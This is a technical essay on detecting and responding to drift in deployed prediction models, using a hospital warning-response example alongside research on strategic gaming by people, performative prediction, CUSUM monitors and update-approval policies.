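Changes in average phone use would have been weak evidence of this gaming. Among people who saw the income formula, outgoing calls rose by about 12 a week (standard error 9) and outgoing texts fell by about 16 (standard error 15), so neither change is clearly different from zero. But the error of the income prediction was 19% higher when the formula was disclosed. The exact size of that increase is uncertain because the comparison uses only 85 and 91 weekly observations.

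If everyone gaming a system shifted their behaviour by the same amount, the average would move but the ranking of people would stay the same, and changing the constant in the formula would correct the predictions. The harm comes from differences in how much people game. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. A detector that monitors the average is therefore best at catching uniform shifts, which do the least harm.

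The experiment shows that people can start gaming within a week of seeing a formula. It gives little evidence of how gaming spreads after that, because the researchers deliberately limited learning. For example, nobody who had seen the formula for an outcome later received an offer for the same outcome with the formula hidden. The study also didn't test a change detector. The researchers could detect the gaming because they knew people's incomes and assigned the rules at random. A lender without either advantage would have found out only when loans went unpaid.

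### When a model changes the data it predicts

Gaming is one way for a model to change the behaviour it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the broader idea of performative prediction, in which a model's predictions, or decisions based on them, affect the data the model will meet later. In their notation, θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people respond to that model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on those data:

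$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Ordinary training treats the data as fixed. Here, changing the model's parameters θ changes both its predictions and the cases used to evaluate them. Drift caused this way is called performative drift, and drift from any other source is called intrinsic drift.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes two kinds of feedback that matter for monitoring. In self-negating feedback, a prediction helps to prevent what it predicts. For example, a hospital may give extra care to patients who are predicted to return soon after discharge, and some of them then stay well. In self-fulfilling feedback, a prediction helps to bring about its outcome, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because a model predicts death. An accuracy monitor is misleading in both cases,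 because it counts patients kept well by the extra care as errors and deaths that the withdrawal of treatment helped to cause as correct predictions.

According to Fybish and Susnjak, work on strategic classification usually assumes that gaming changes people's features but not the relation between features and outcomes, which would make it virtual drift. Björkegren and colleagues say that gaming changes the relation as well. The cut-off example supports them from the point of view of the office, which sees only recorded scores. Before the gaming, everyone with a recorded score between 47 and 50 was entitled to the benefit. After one year, 200 of the 993 people in that range are not. The relation between recorded score and entitlement has changed, although nobody's real need has.

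### When retraining settles down

The usual response to performative drift is to retrain the model on the new data. People then respond to the new model, which changes the data again, and this cycle may or may not end. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk. A stable model and an optimal one can differ, because a different model might have led people to behave in a way that was easier to predict.

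Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025), in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, note that repeated retraining is known to settle only under strict assumptions. A small invented case shows the main one. The hospital forecasts next month's response rate, and managers send fewer reminders when the forecast is high. Each extra point in the forecast lowers the actual rate by s points:

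$$\text{actual rate}=50-s\,(\text{forecast}-50)$$

If the hospital uses the latest actual rate as its next forecast, the forecast's difference from 50% is multiplied by −s each time. The forecasts settle if s is less than 1, meaning that the reaction to a change in the forecast is smaller than the change itself. They swing ever more widely if s is greater than 1.

| Reaction | Data used for retraining | First four forecasts |
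|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | Latest month | 55, 47.5, 51.3, 49.4 |
| s = 1.2 | Latest month | 55, 44, 57.2, 41.4 |
| s = 1.2 | Average of all months | 55, 44, 50.6, 50.2 |

When people react strongly, retraining on only the latest month fails to settle, but retraining on all the months since the first forecast settles quickly, because each new result changes the average less than the one before. The advice is the opposite for tracking an outside trend, because old data then cause a harmful lag.

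Björkegren and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulation designed to show how standard methods can fail. A prediction rule had a squared error of 0.27 before anyone gamed it and 3,961 afterwards. When they retrained it on all earlier rounds, letting people adapt each time, the error fell to 626 after one retraining, 8.4 after two, 2.1 after a hundred and 1.96 after a thousand. A rule that anticipated the gaming reached 1.94 at once. When they retrained on the previous round alone, the weight on the easily gamed behaviour never settled and alternated between high and low.

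A system can settle down and still be unsafe. Suppose the hospital's actual rate were 60% minus half the forecast. Forecasts would settle at 40% and be exactly right, with no drift, but the rate would be below the 42% that the safety argument requires.

Retraining can also hide how far behaviour has moved. Makowski and colleagues simulated ten rounds of performative drift in credit data. A classifier retrained every round stayed about 72% accurate, while the original classifier's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 63.4%. Meanwhile, the distance between the current and original data grew almost twelvefold. This distance grew less when the model driving the drift stayed fixed, because each retraining could send the drift in a new direction. The researchers conclude that less frequent retraining may be better when true outcomes are scarce.

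### Separating the model's effect from outside change

An ordinary detector can show that data have changed but not whether the model caused the change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, built a detector for this purpose called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, or CB-PDD. It works like an experiment:

1. It divides the range of one input into bands and ignores the model. Every case in one band gets the prediction 1, and every case in the next band gets 0.
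2. After a set number of cases, called a trial, it swaps the predictions.
3. For each trial and each class, it compares the first cases with the last and measures how the mix has changed, separately for correct and incorrect predictions.
4. After many trials, it uses a rank test to check whether the changes differ between the two groups.

If predictions influence who arrives, the mix of arrivals should change with the swaps. We have no reason to expect an outside change to follow that schedule, so over many trials it should affect both groups about equally.

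Gower-Winter and colleagues tested CB-PDD on artificial streams of 100,000 cases, normally with trials of 1,000 cases and 50 runs per setting. In the simulations, a certain prediction made similar cases more likely to appear later. CB-PDD detected strong feedback in nearly every run, and longer trials helped it detect weaker feedback. In a test where predictions made similar cases less likely, it detected fairly strong feedback in 100% of runs, feedback a tenth as strong in 50%, and feedback a hundredth as strong in 4%. That 4% is lower than the false alarm rate with no feedback, which was 10% of runs.

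False alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs across the experiments. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but the test used a 1% significance level for each of two classes, which should produce false alarms in about 2% of runs. A hospital could not assume that its false alarm rate would match the one implied by the significance level.

Outside drift caused fewer problems. Sudden changes reduced detection substantially only when they came more often than the trials, and slow movement in the data had little effect. However, the researchers note that if a cluster of cases drifts slowly from one band into the next during a trial, CB-PDD can mistake the movement for an effect of the predictions.

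When monitoring data shaped by a simple fixed classifier, ADWIN did better than CB-PDD at all but the weakest feedback, although it cannot identify the cause of the drift. DDM, which looks for rising errors, detected nothing in any scenario, because self-fulfilling feedback can make a classifier more accurate. CB-PDD worked less well when part of the stream went to the fixed classifier, because that classifier soon brought the data to a stable state with no performative drift left to find.

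The researchers also added artificial feedback to three real data sets, on drinking water, loans and credit card fraud. CB-PDD almost always detected all but the weakest feedback in the water and loan data. It detected none in the fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent.

Nobody has yet shown that CB-PDD works on performative drift that arose naturally, and Makowski and colleagues knew of no public data set known to contain such drift. CB-PDD was tried only on two-class problems where the true outcome was available for every case. The statistical test was run once, at the end of the data stream, so the method does not yet raise alarms while data are arriving. It also has to make wrong predictions deliberately, which would be hard to justify when the predictions concern hazards to patients.

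CB-PDD would probably miss people who adapt slowly. At 200 warnings a week, a trial of 1,000 cases would last five weeks, and a stream of 100,000 cases would take almost ten years. To be detected, clinicians would have to respond noticeably to each swap within five weeks and then reverse their response after the next one. People who take a year to learn a rule would change very little within a trial.

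## Re-measuring, resetting and responding

Routine upkeep of a monitor can erase the evidence of a slow decline. Staff recalculate the baseline, restart the monitor after false alarms and adjust the threshold when alarms become a nuisance. NHS England (2019), for example, gives hospital teams guidance on when to recalculate the limits on their control charts.

### How recalibration uses up a tolerance

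Suppose the hospital's response rate falls by 3 points a quarter, a little over half as fast as in the usual example. Every quarter, staff compare the current rate with the last baseline, see that the fall is well within the 8-point tolerance, and make the current rate the new baseline.

| Quarter | New baseline | Fall since last baseline | Fall since validation | Limit, if staff subtract 8 points from the new baseline |
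|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | – | 42% |
| 1 | 47% | 3 points | 3 points | 39% |
| 2 | 44% | 3 points | 6 points | 36% |
| 3 | 41% | 3 points | 9 points | 33% |
| 4 | 38% | 3 points | 12 points | 30% |

After the third recalibration, the accepted rate is already one at which the safety argument is false. The fourth brings the rate to 38%, although no single step changed it by close to 8 points.

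The CUSUM doesn't help if it gets the new target each quarter. On a smooth decline, its total would reach only about 1.1 of the 5 needed for an alarm before each restart. A baseline averaged over the whole quarter would lag behind the current rate and bring the total to about 4.6, close enough to the threshold that noise would often set off an alarm. With the target left at 50%, the same CUSUM would raise an alarm in week 20, when the rate is 45.4%, almost 15 weeks before the rate reaches 42%.

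*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in software updates. It uses the term "bio-creep", which comes from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was compared with. In one simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing updates to a diagnostic program. Each was a little worse at detecting illness and a little better at clearing healthy patients, or the reverse. An update passed if tests showed that it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. When updates were compared with the last approved version, about nine passed and both measures fell from 79% to 72%. When they were compared with the original version, both measures stayed at about 78%.

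The hospital can protect itself in the same way by freezing the 50% from validation and the 42% limit, and by keeping a running record of every change it accepts, with the date and reason. After two quarters, staff would see from the record that 6 of the 8 points between those two figures were gone, so they could not accept another 3.

Such a record doesn't become less accurate as it grows. If each entry starts from the measurement that ended the previous one, the entries add up to the difference between the first measurement and the latest, and the errors in between cancel. Errors build up when the hospital changes how it measures, such as by redefining what counts as a warning. It should then use both the old and new methods for several weeks and record the difference between their results.

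### Restarting the count or moving the target

After an alarm, staff can reset the CUSUM's total to zero, change its target, or do both, and the choice greatly affects when the next alarm comes. Suppose the usual decline of 0.42 points a week triggers an alarm in week 13 or 14, and staff wrongly decide that nothing has changed. If they reset the total and leave the target at 50%, the next alarm comes about four weeks later, when the rate is still just under 43%. If they also move the target to the current 44.4%, the next alarm comes around week 27, eight weeks after the safety argument has failed.

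Restarting the evidence can even be useful. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that compares predicted and observed events in fixed risk groups. If the totals run from the day of deployment, the test covers the whole period at once, so the paper recommends restarting them every month or quarter to follow drift. Restarting does not hide a slow change as long as the predictions compared with the observed events stay the same.

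A compromise is to hold the reference fixed between alarms and reset it at each one. Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* for a program that predicts interference on a radio link. When their CUSUM detector confirms a change, they use the data since its total was last zero to build a new reference and redraw the program's categories.

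This works well for prediction. The median delay before an alarm was mostly 200 to 370 observations after sudden changes, but 1,500 to 1,850 for a slow ramp and for changes in traffic load. The ramp lasted 5,000 observations, so about a third of it had passed by the first alarm. Mahmood and colleagues also found that discarding older data at each alarm made predictions worse. After one sudden change, the share of predictions that were high enough dipped to 87% when they discarded the history and only to 96% when they kept it. Keeping it also meant that false alarms did little harm, which mattered because there were about five in each run without drift.

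In the hospital, an anchored window would raise the first alarm on time. The CUSUM's total leaves zero after about week 4, so the new baseline would be the average of weeks 5 to 13, or 46.2%. The second alarm would come around week 22, with the rate below 41%, and would move the baseline to about 42.4%. Each reset would record a fall of roughly 4 points. Anchoring is better than a baseline that moves every week because it prevents a decline from continuing indefinitely without an alarm. But the hospital still needs the original 50% to compare the total fall with the tolerance.

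The original reference is also worth keeping in case behaviour returns to it. In one of Mahmood and colleagues' tests, interference tripled and later fell back to its starting level. After it fell, a predictor that had kept its original categories used fewer resources than the one that had redrawn them.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* describes a way to adjust the alarm threshold automatically. After each alarm, three versions of a classifier run side by side on the next few batches of data. One was adapted a batch before the alarm, one at the alarm, and one not at all. If the early version is the most accurate, the alarm was probably late, and the method lowers the threshold. If the unchanged version is the most accurate, the method treats the alarm as false and raises the threshold.

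On an airline dataset, this cut one detector's alarms from 36 to 3 and raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. But with another detector on the same data, and a classifier that trained only after alarms, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 52.2%. The paper also proves that the best changing threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one. This is a weak result, because a changing threshold has the option of staying fixed, and finding the best sequence of thresholds requires hindsight.

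The more serious problem for the hospital is that the goal is to maximise accuracy. The paper argues that detecting every drift may not achieve this, because adapting to a subtle change can make a classifier forget something useful. That is a good reason not to retrain, but it doesn't make the alarm false. In the earlier example, the prediction program stayed 70% accurate while the response rate fell from 50% to 35%. Comparing accuracy would show no benefit from adapting, so the threshold could rise after each alarm.

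Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied an adjustment that leaves the goal unchanged. A program decides a case itself when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. It is supposed to be right in 95% of the cases it decides alone. Brom ran streams of 9,000 cases containing a change and checked whether the program met that rate in each later window of 500 cases.

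| Method | Windows that broke the promise: new kinds of request | Swapped labels | Harmless change of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 94% | 96% | 3% |
| Retraining every 3,000 cases | 83% | 62% | 26% |
| New threshold in every window | 37% | 21% | 0% |

Resetting the threshold using freshly checked cases worked best because the program then decided fewer cases alone. With this method, people had to label 302 of every 1,000 cases under the first change and 572 under the second. Scheduled retraining did real damage when the change was harmless. Brom's comparison with resetting the threshold was exploratory, and even resetting it broke the promise in more than a third of windows under one change. Brom concludes that such a drift "calls for a human decision on the model".

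An automatic adjustment can change how much work the system does, but it should not change the standard the system has to meet. Brom's threshold moves so that the 95% can stay fixed. A hospital can likewise let its monitor adjust automatically to things that the decline doesn't affect, such as the number of warnings in a week (with 100 instead of 200, the standard error is 5 points) or a seasonal pattern fixed in advance. It should not let recent response rates change the limit.

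### Two detectors and a calendar

A workable arrangement includes a weekly chart with a limit of three standard errors to detect jumps, and a CUSUM with its target fixed at 50% to detect slow change. Together they would raise a false alarm about once every eight or nine years, if weeks are independent. The two are worth pairing because a detector that relies on accumulated evidence, such as the CUSUM, may respond late, or never, to a brief or quickly reversing change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own monitor, which suits persistent drift.

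The third part is to re-measure on fixed dates, whether or not anything has raised an alarm. Each re-measurement should include a random sample of patients' charts, because both detectors may be counting clicks that no longer mean a hazard was corrected.

The size of the sample depends on the difference it has to detect. Suppose the hospital wants to tell a rate of 46%, which leaves some room, from 42%, which leaves none. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm at 46% and wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of an alarm at 42%. The number of warnings needed is

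$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.84)\times 0.5}{0.04}\right)^2\approx 965$$

Here 1.645 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to 5% and 80%, 0.5 is the largest possible standard deviation of a single yes-or-no outcome, and 0.04 is the difference. This takes five weeks at 200 warnings a week, but would take 48 weeks at 20 chart reviews a week. Telling 50% from 42% needs only about 241 charts, or 12 weeks.

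With 965 warnings, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the check fails if the measured rate is below 43.4%. A hospital with a true rate of exactly 42% would still pass one time in five, which is generous for a safety argument. The hospital could instead set the pass mark so that a true rate of 42% passes only 5% of the time. With the same 965 warnings, this raises the pass mark to 44.6%, and a hospital with a true rate of 46% would fail one time in five. The second rule is better here because a needless investigation usually does less harm than relying on a false safety argument.

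Repeating a check makes a false alarm more likely. In a simulation in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, ten checks at the 5% level produced a false alarm in 21% of runs, while ten at the 0.5% level did so in 3% of runs. The stricter level requires more data. With a 0.5% risk of a false alarm at 46% and the same power, the hospital would need about 1,800 warnings, or nine weeks of data.

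The interval between checks should depend on how much room is left. If the measured rate is p, the rate could be falling by s points a week, and staff need r weeks to act, the next result should arrive within

$$\frac{p-42}{s}-r-2\ \text{weeks}$$

The final 2 is there because a five-week sample is, on average, two weeks old. With s = 0.42 and r = 2, a result of 50% allows 15 weeks and one of 46% allows fewer than six. A cautious hospital would use the lower confidence limit for p instead of the estimate.

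Quarterly checks alone would be too slow to catch the usual decline. The first check, covering weeks 9 to 13, would measure about 45.4% and pass roughly two times in three. The second would almost certainly fail, but not until week 26, which is seven weeks too late. Under the formula, if the first result is 45.4%, the next check is due by week 17, and it would fail about three times in four.

### After an alarm or a failed check

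The hospital should decide how to respond to an alarm before one occurs, when nobody has a reason to explain it away. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, provides a precedent. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, a law firm's account of the December 2024 version, manufacturers generally need a new application when a software modification could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness. A plan agreed in advance can remove that need. But the requirement applies to software modifications, so it does not cover a hospital where clinicians slowly stop responding while the software stays the same.

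A software update may have changed what counts as a click, or started sending some warnings twice, so staff should confirm the measurement. They should audit existing records first, because while they waited for new ones the rate would fall from about 44.4% at the CUSUM's alarm to 42.3% five weeks later.

To check for a seasonal pattern or a change in who is present, staff can compare the rate with the same weeks of earlier years and break it down by severity of hazard and clinicians' experience. An explanation helps them choose a remedy, but it doesn't make the safety argument true again. If a staff shortage brings the rate to 41% every August, the argument is false every August. Even if more of the warnings now concern minor hazards, the number of uncorrected hazards may still exceed its limit of 116. The hospital may decide that minor hazards should count for less, but that is a new argument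 and needs its own limit.

The hospital could narrow its claim by no longer relying on the warnings in some wards, or by claiming only that clinicians respond to severe ones. It has to test the narrower claim on new data, because a group it picked for good results will look better than it is. If half of all warnings are severe, collecting 965 severe ones takes almost ten weeks.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents an automatic policy for updates that lets the software decline to make a prediction, at a fixed penalty. If conditions change smoothly, the average risk stays within a chosen margin above that penalty, even when the proposed updates are bad. The guarantee requires the true outcomes for a representative sample in every period. It covers the average over the whole deployment, so a bad final stretch could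 still go unnoticed.

If overload or habituation caused the decline, the hospital can restore the earlier conditions by sending fewer warnings or changing their design. It should measure the recovery against the original 50%, not the rate at the time of the alarm, and check again after a few months in case the recovery does not last.

**After the model is refitted, the conclusion needs to be proved again.** Retraining can make a model accurate again without making the conclusions proved from the old one true again. Suppose the response rate has settled at 38% and a refitted model predicts exactly that. Of 200 hazards a week, 124 now go uncorrected, which is over the limit of 116. The old proof required a response rate of at least 42%, so its conclusion is now false even though the new model is accurate.

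*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack detection system, trained on data from 2015, that raised more and more false alarms as normal operation changed. Recalibrating it with data from 2017 brought false alarms back under control, as did retraining it, but the models detected only two of six attacks.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares four policies for a loan model: never updating it, recalibrating its probabilities every period, retraining it every period on the last three years, and acting only when drift and reliability pass set thresholds. Any of them might keep the hospital's predictions good, but the hospital would still have to redo its safety calculation with the new response rate to see whether the conclusion holds.

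If the argument doesn't hold, the system has to change. For example, pharmacists might review the warnings that clinicians ignore and correct a fifth of the hazards involved. At a response rate of 38%, this would reduce the number of uncorrected hazards from 124 to 99, and the argument would hold as long as the response rate was at least 27.5%. But the argument would then also depend on the pharmacists, whose behaviour can drift too.

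Refitting needs enough data from after the change. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) found that choosing this amount separately for each drift improved accuracy and stability, and that updating a model continuously in small steps was often not enough after a sudden change. In a slow decline, the change may still be under way, so there may be no such data yet. The hospital needs about 12 weeks of data to estimate a new rate with a standard error of one point, and in that time the usual decline lowers the rate by another 5 points. Until the rate settles, the hospital needs a narrower claim or a temporary safeguard, such as a second person checking the ignored warnings.

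### What a fixed reference costs

A fixed reference causes alarms over harmless changes. If the response rate settles at 47%, the safety argument still holds, but a CUSUM with a target of 50% would raise an alarm after about 14 weeks, and again about 14 weeks after each restart. Staff who investigate several of these alarms will want to move the target, and that may be reasonable. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that unnecessary alarms cause delays and make a model much more expensive to run.

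But moving the target to 47% leaves less room for the next decline. The usual CUSUM lets the rate fall by 5.6 points before it raises an alarm, and the new target is only 5 points above the 42% limit. To leave two weeks for a response, the hospital would have to lower the CUSUM's own limit from 5 to about 1.9. By a rough calculation, false alarms would then come about every eight months instead of every 18 years. Alternatively, the hospital could collect more data each week. Either way, it has to redesign the monitor when it accepts a change, and the 42% limit stays the same.

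A baseline also goes out of date. The clinicians, software and patients behind the 50% may all be different five years later, and the old figure may be too easy to meet. Suppose training raises the response rate to 60%, and it later falls to 47%. The rate is only 3 points below the fixed baseline, although it has fallen 13 points and the cause may still be lowering it.

Feng and colleagues saw this in a second simulation, where the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The original program scored only about 70%, so almost any update compared well with it. Judging each update against the original led to a final score of 75%, compared with 80% when each was judged against the last approved version, although that second rule had failed in the first simulation. Comparing each update with every version approved so far worked in both simulations, with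 final scores of about 78% and 80%. The hospital can do something similar by recording its best sustained rate since validation and investigating large falls from it, while still judging the safety argument by the 42% limit.

These simulations assumed a stable population of patients. When the ranking of the programs changed over time, even the stricter rules approved updates that later turned out badly. Feng and colleagues suggest a full review by experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. For the hospital, that would mean repeating the whole validation and proving the conclusion again before a new rate replaces the 50%. If the new rate is 46% and the limit is still 42%, the tolerance becomes 4 percentage points.
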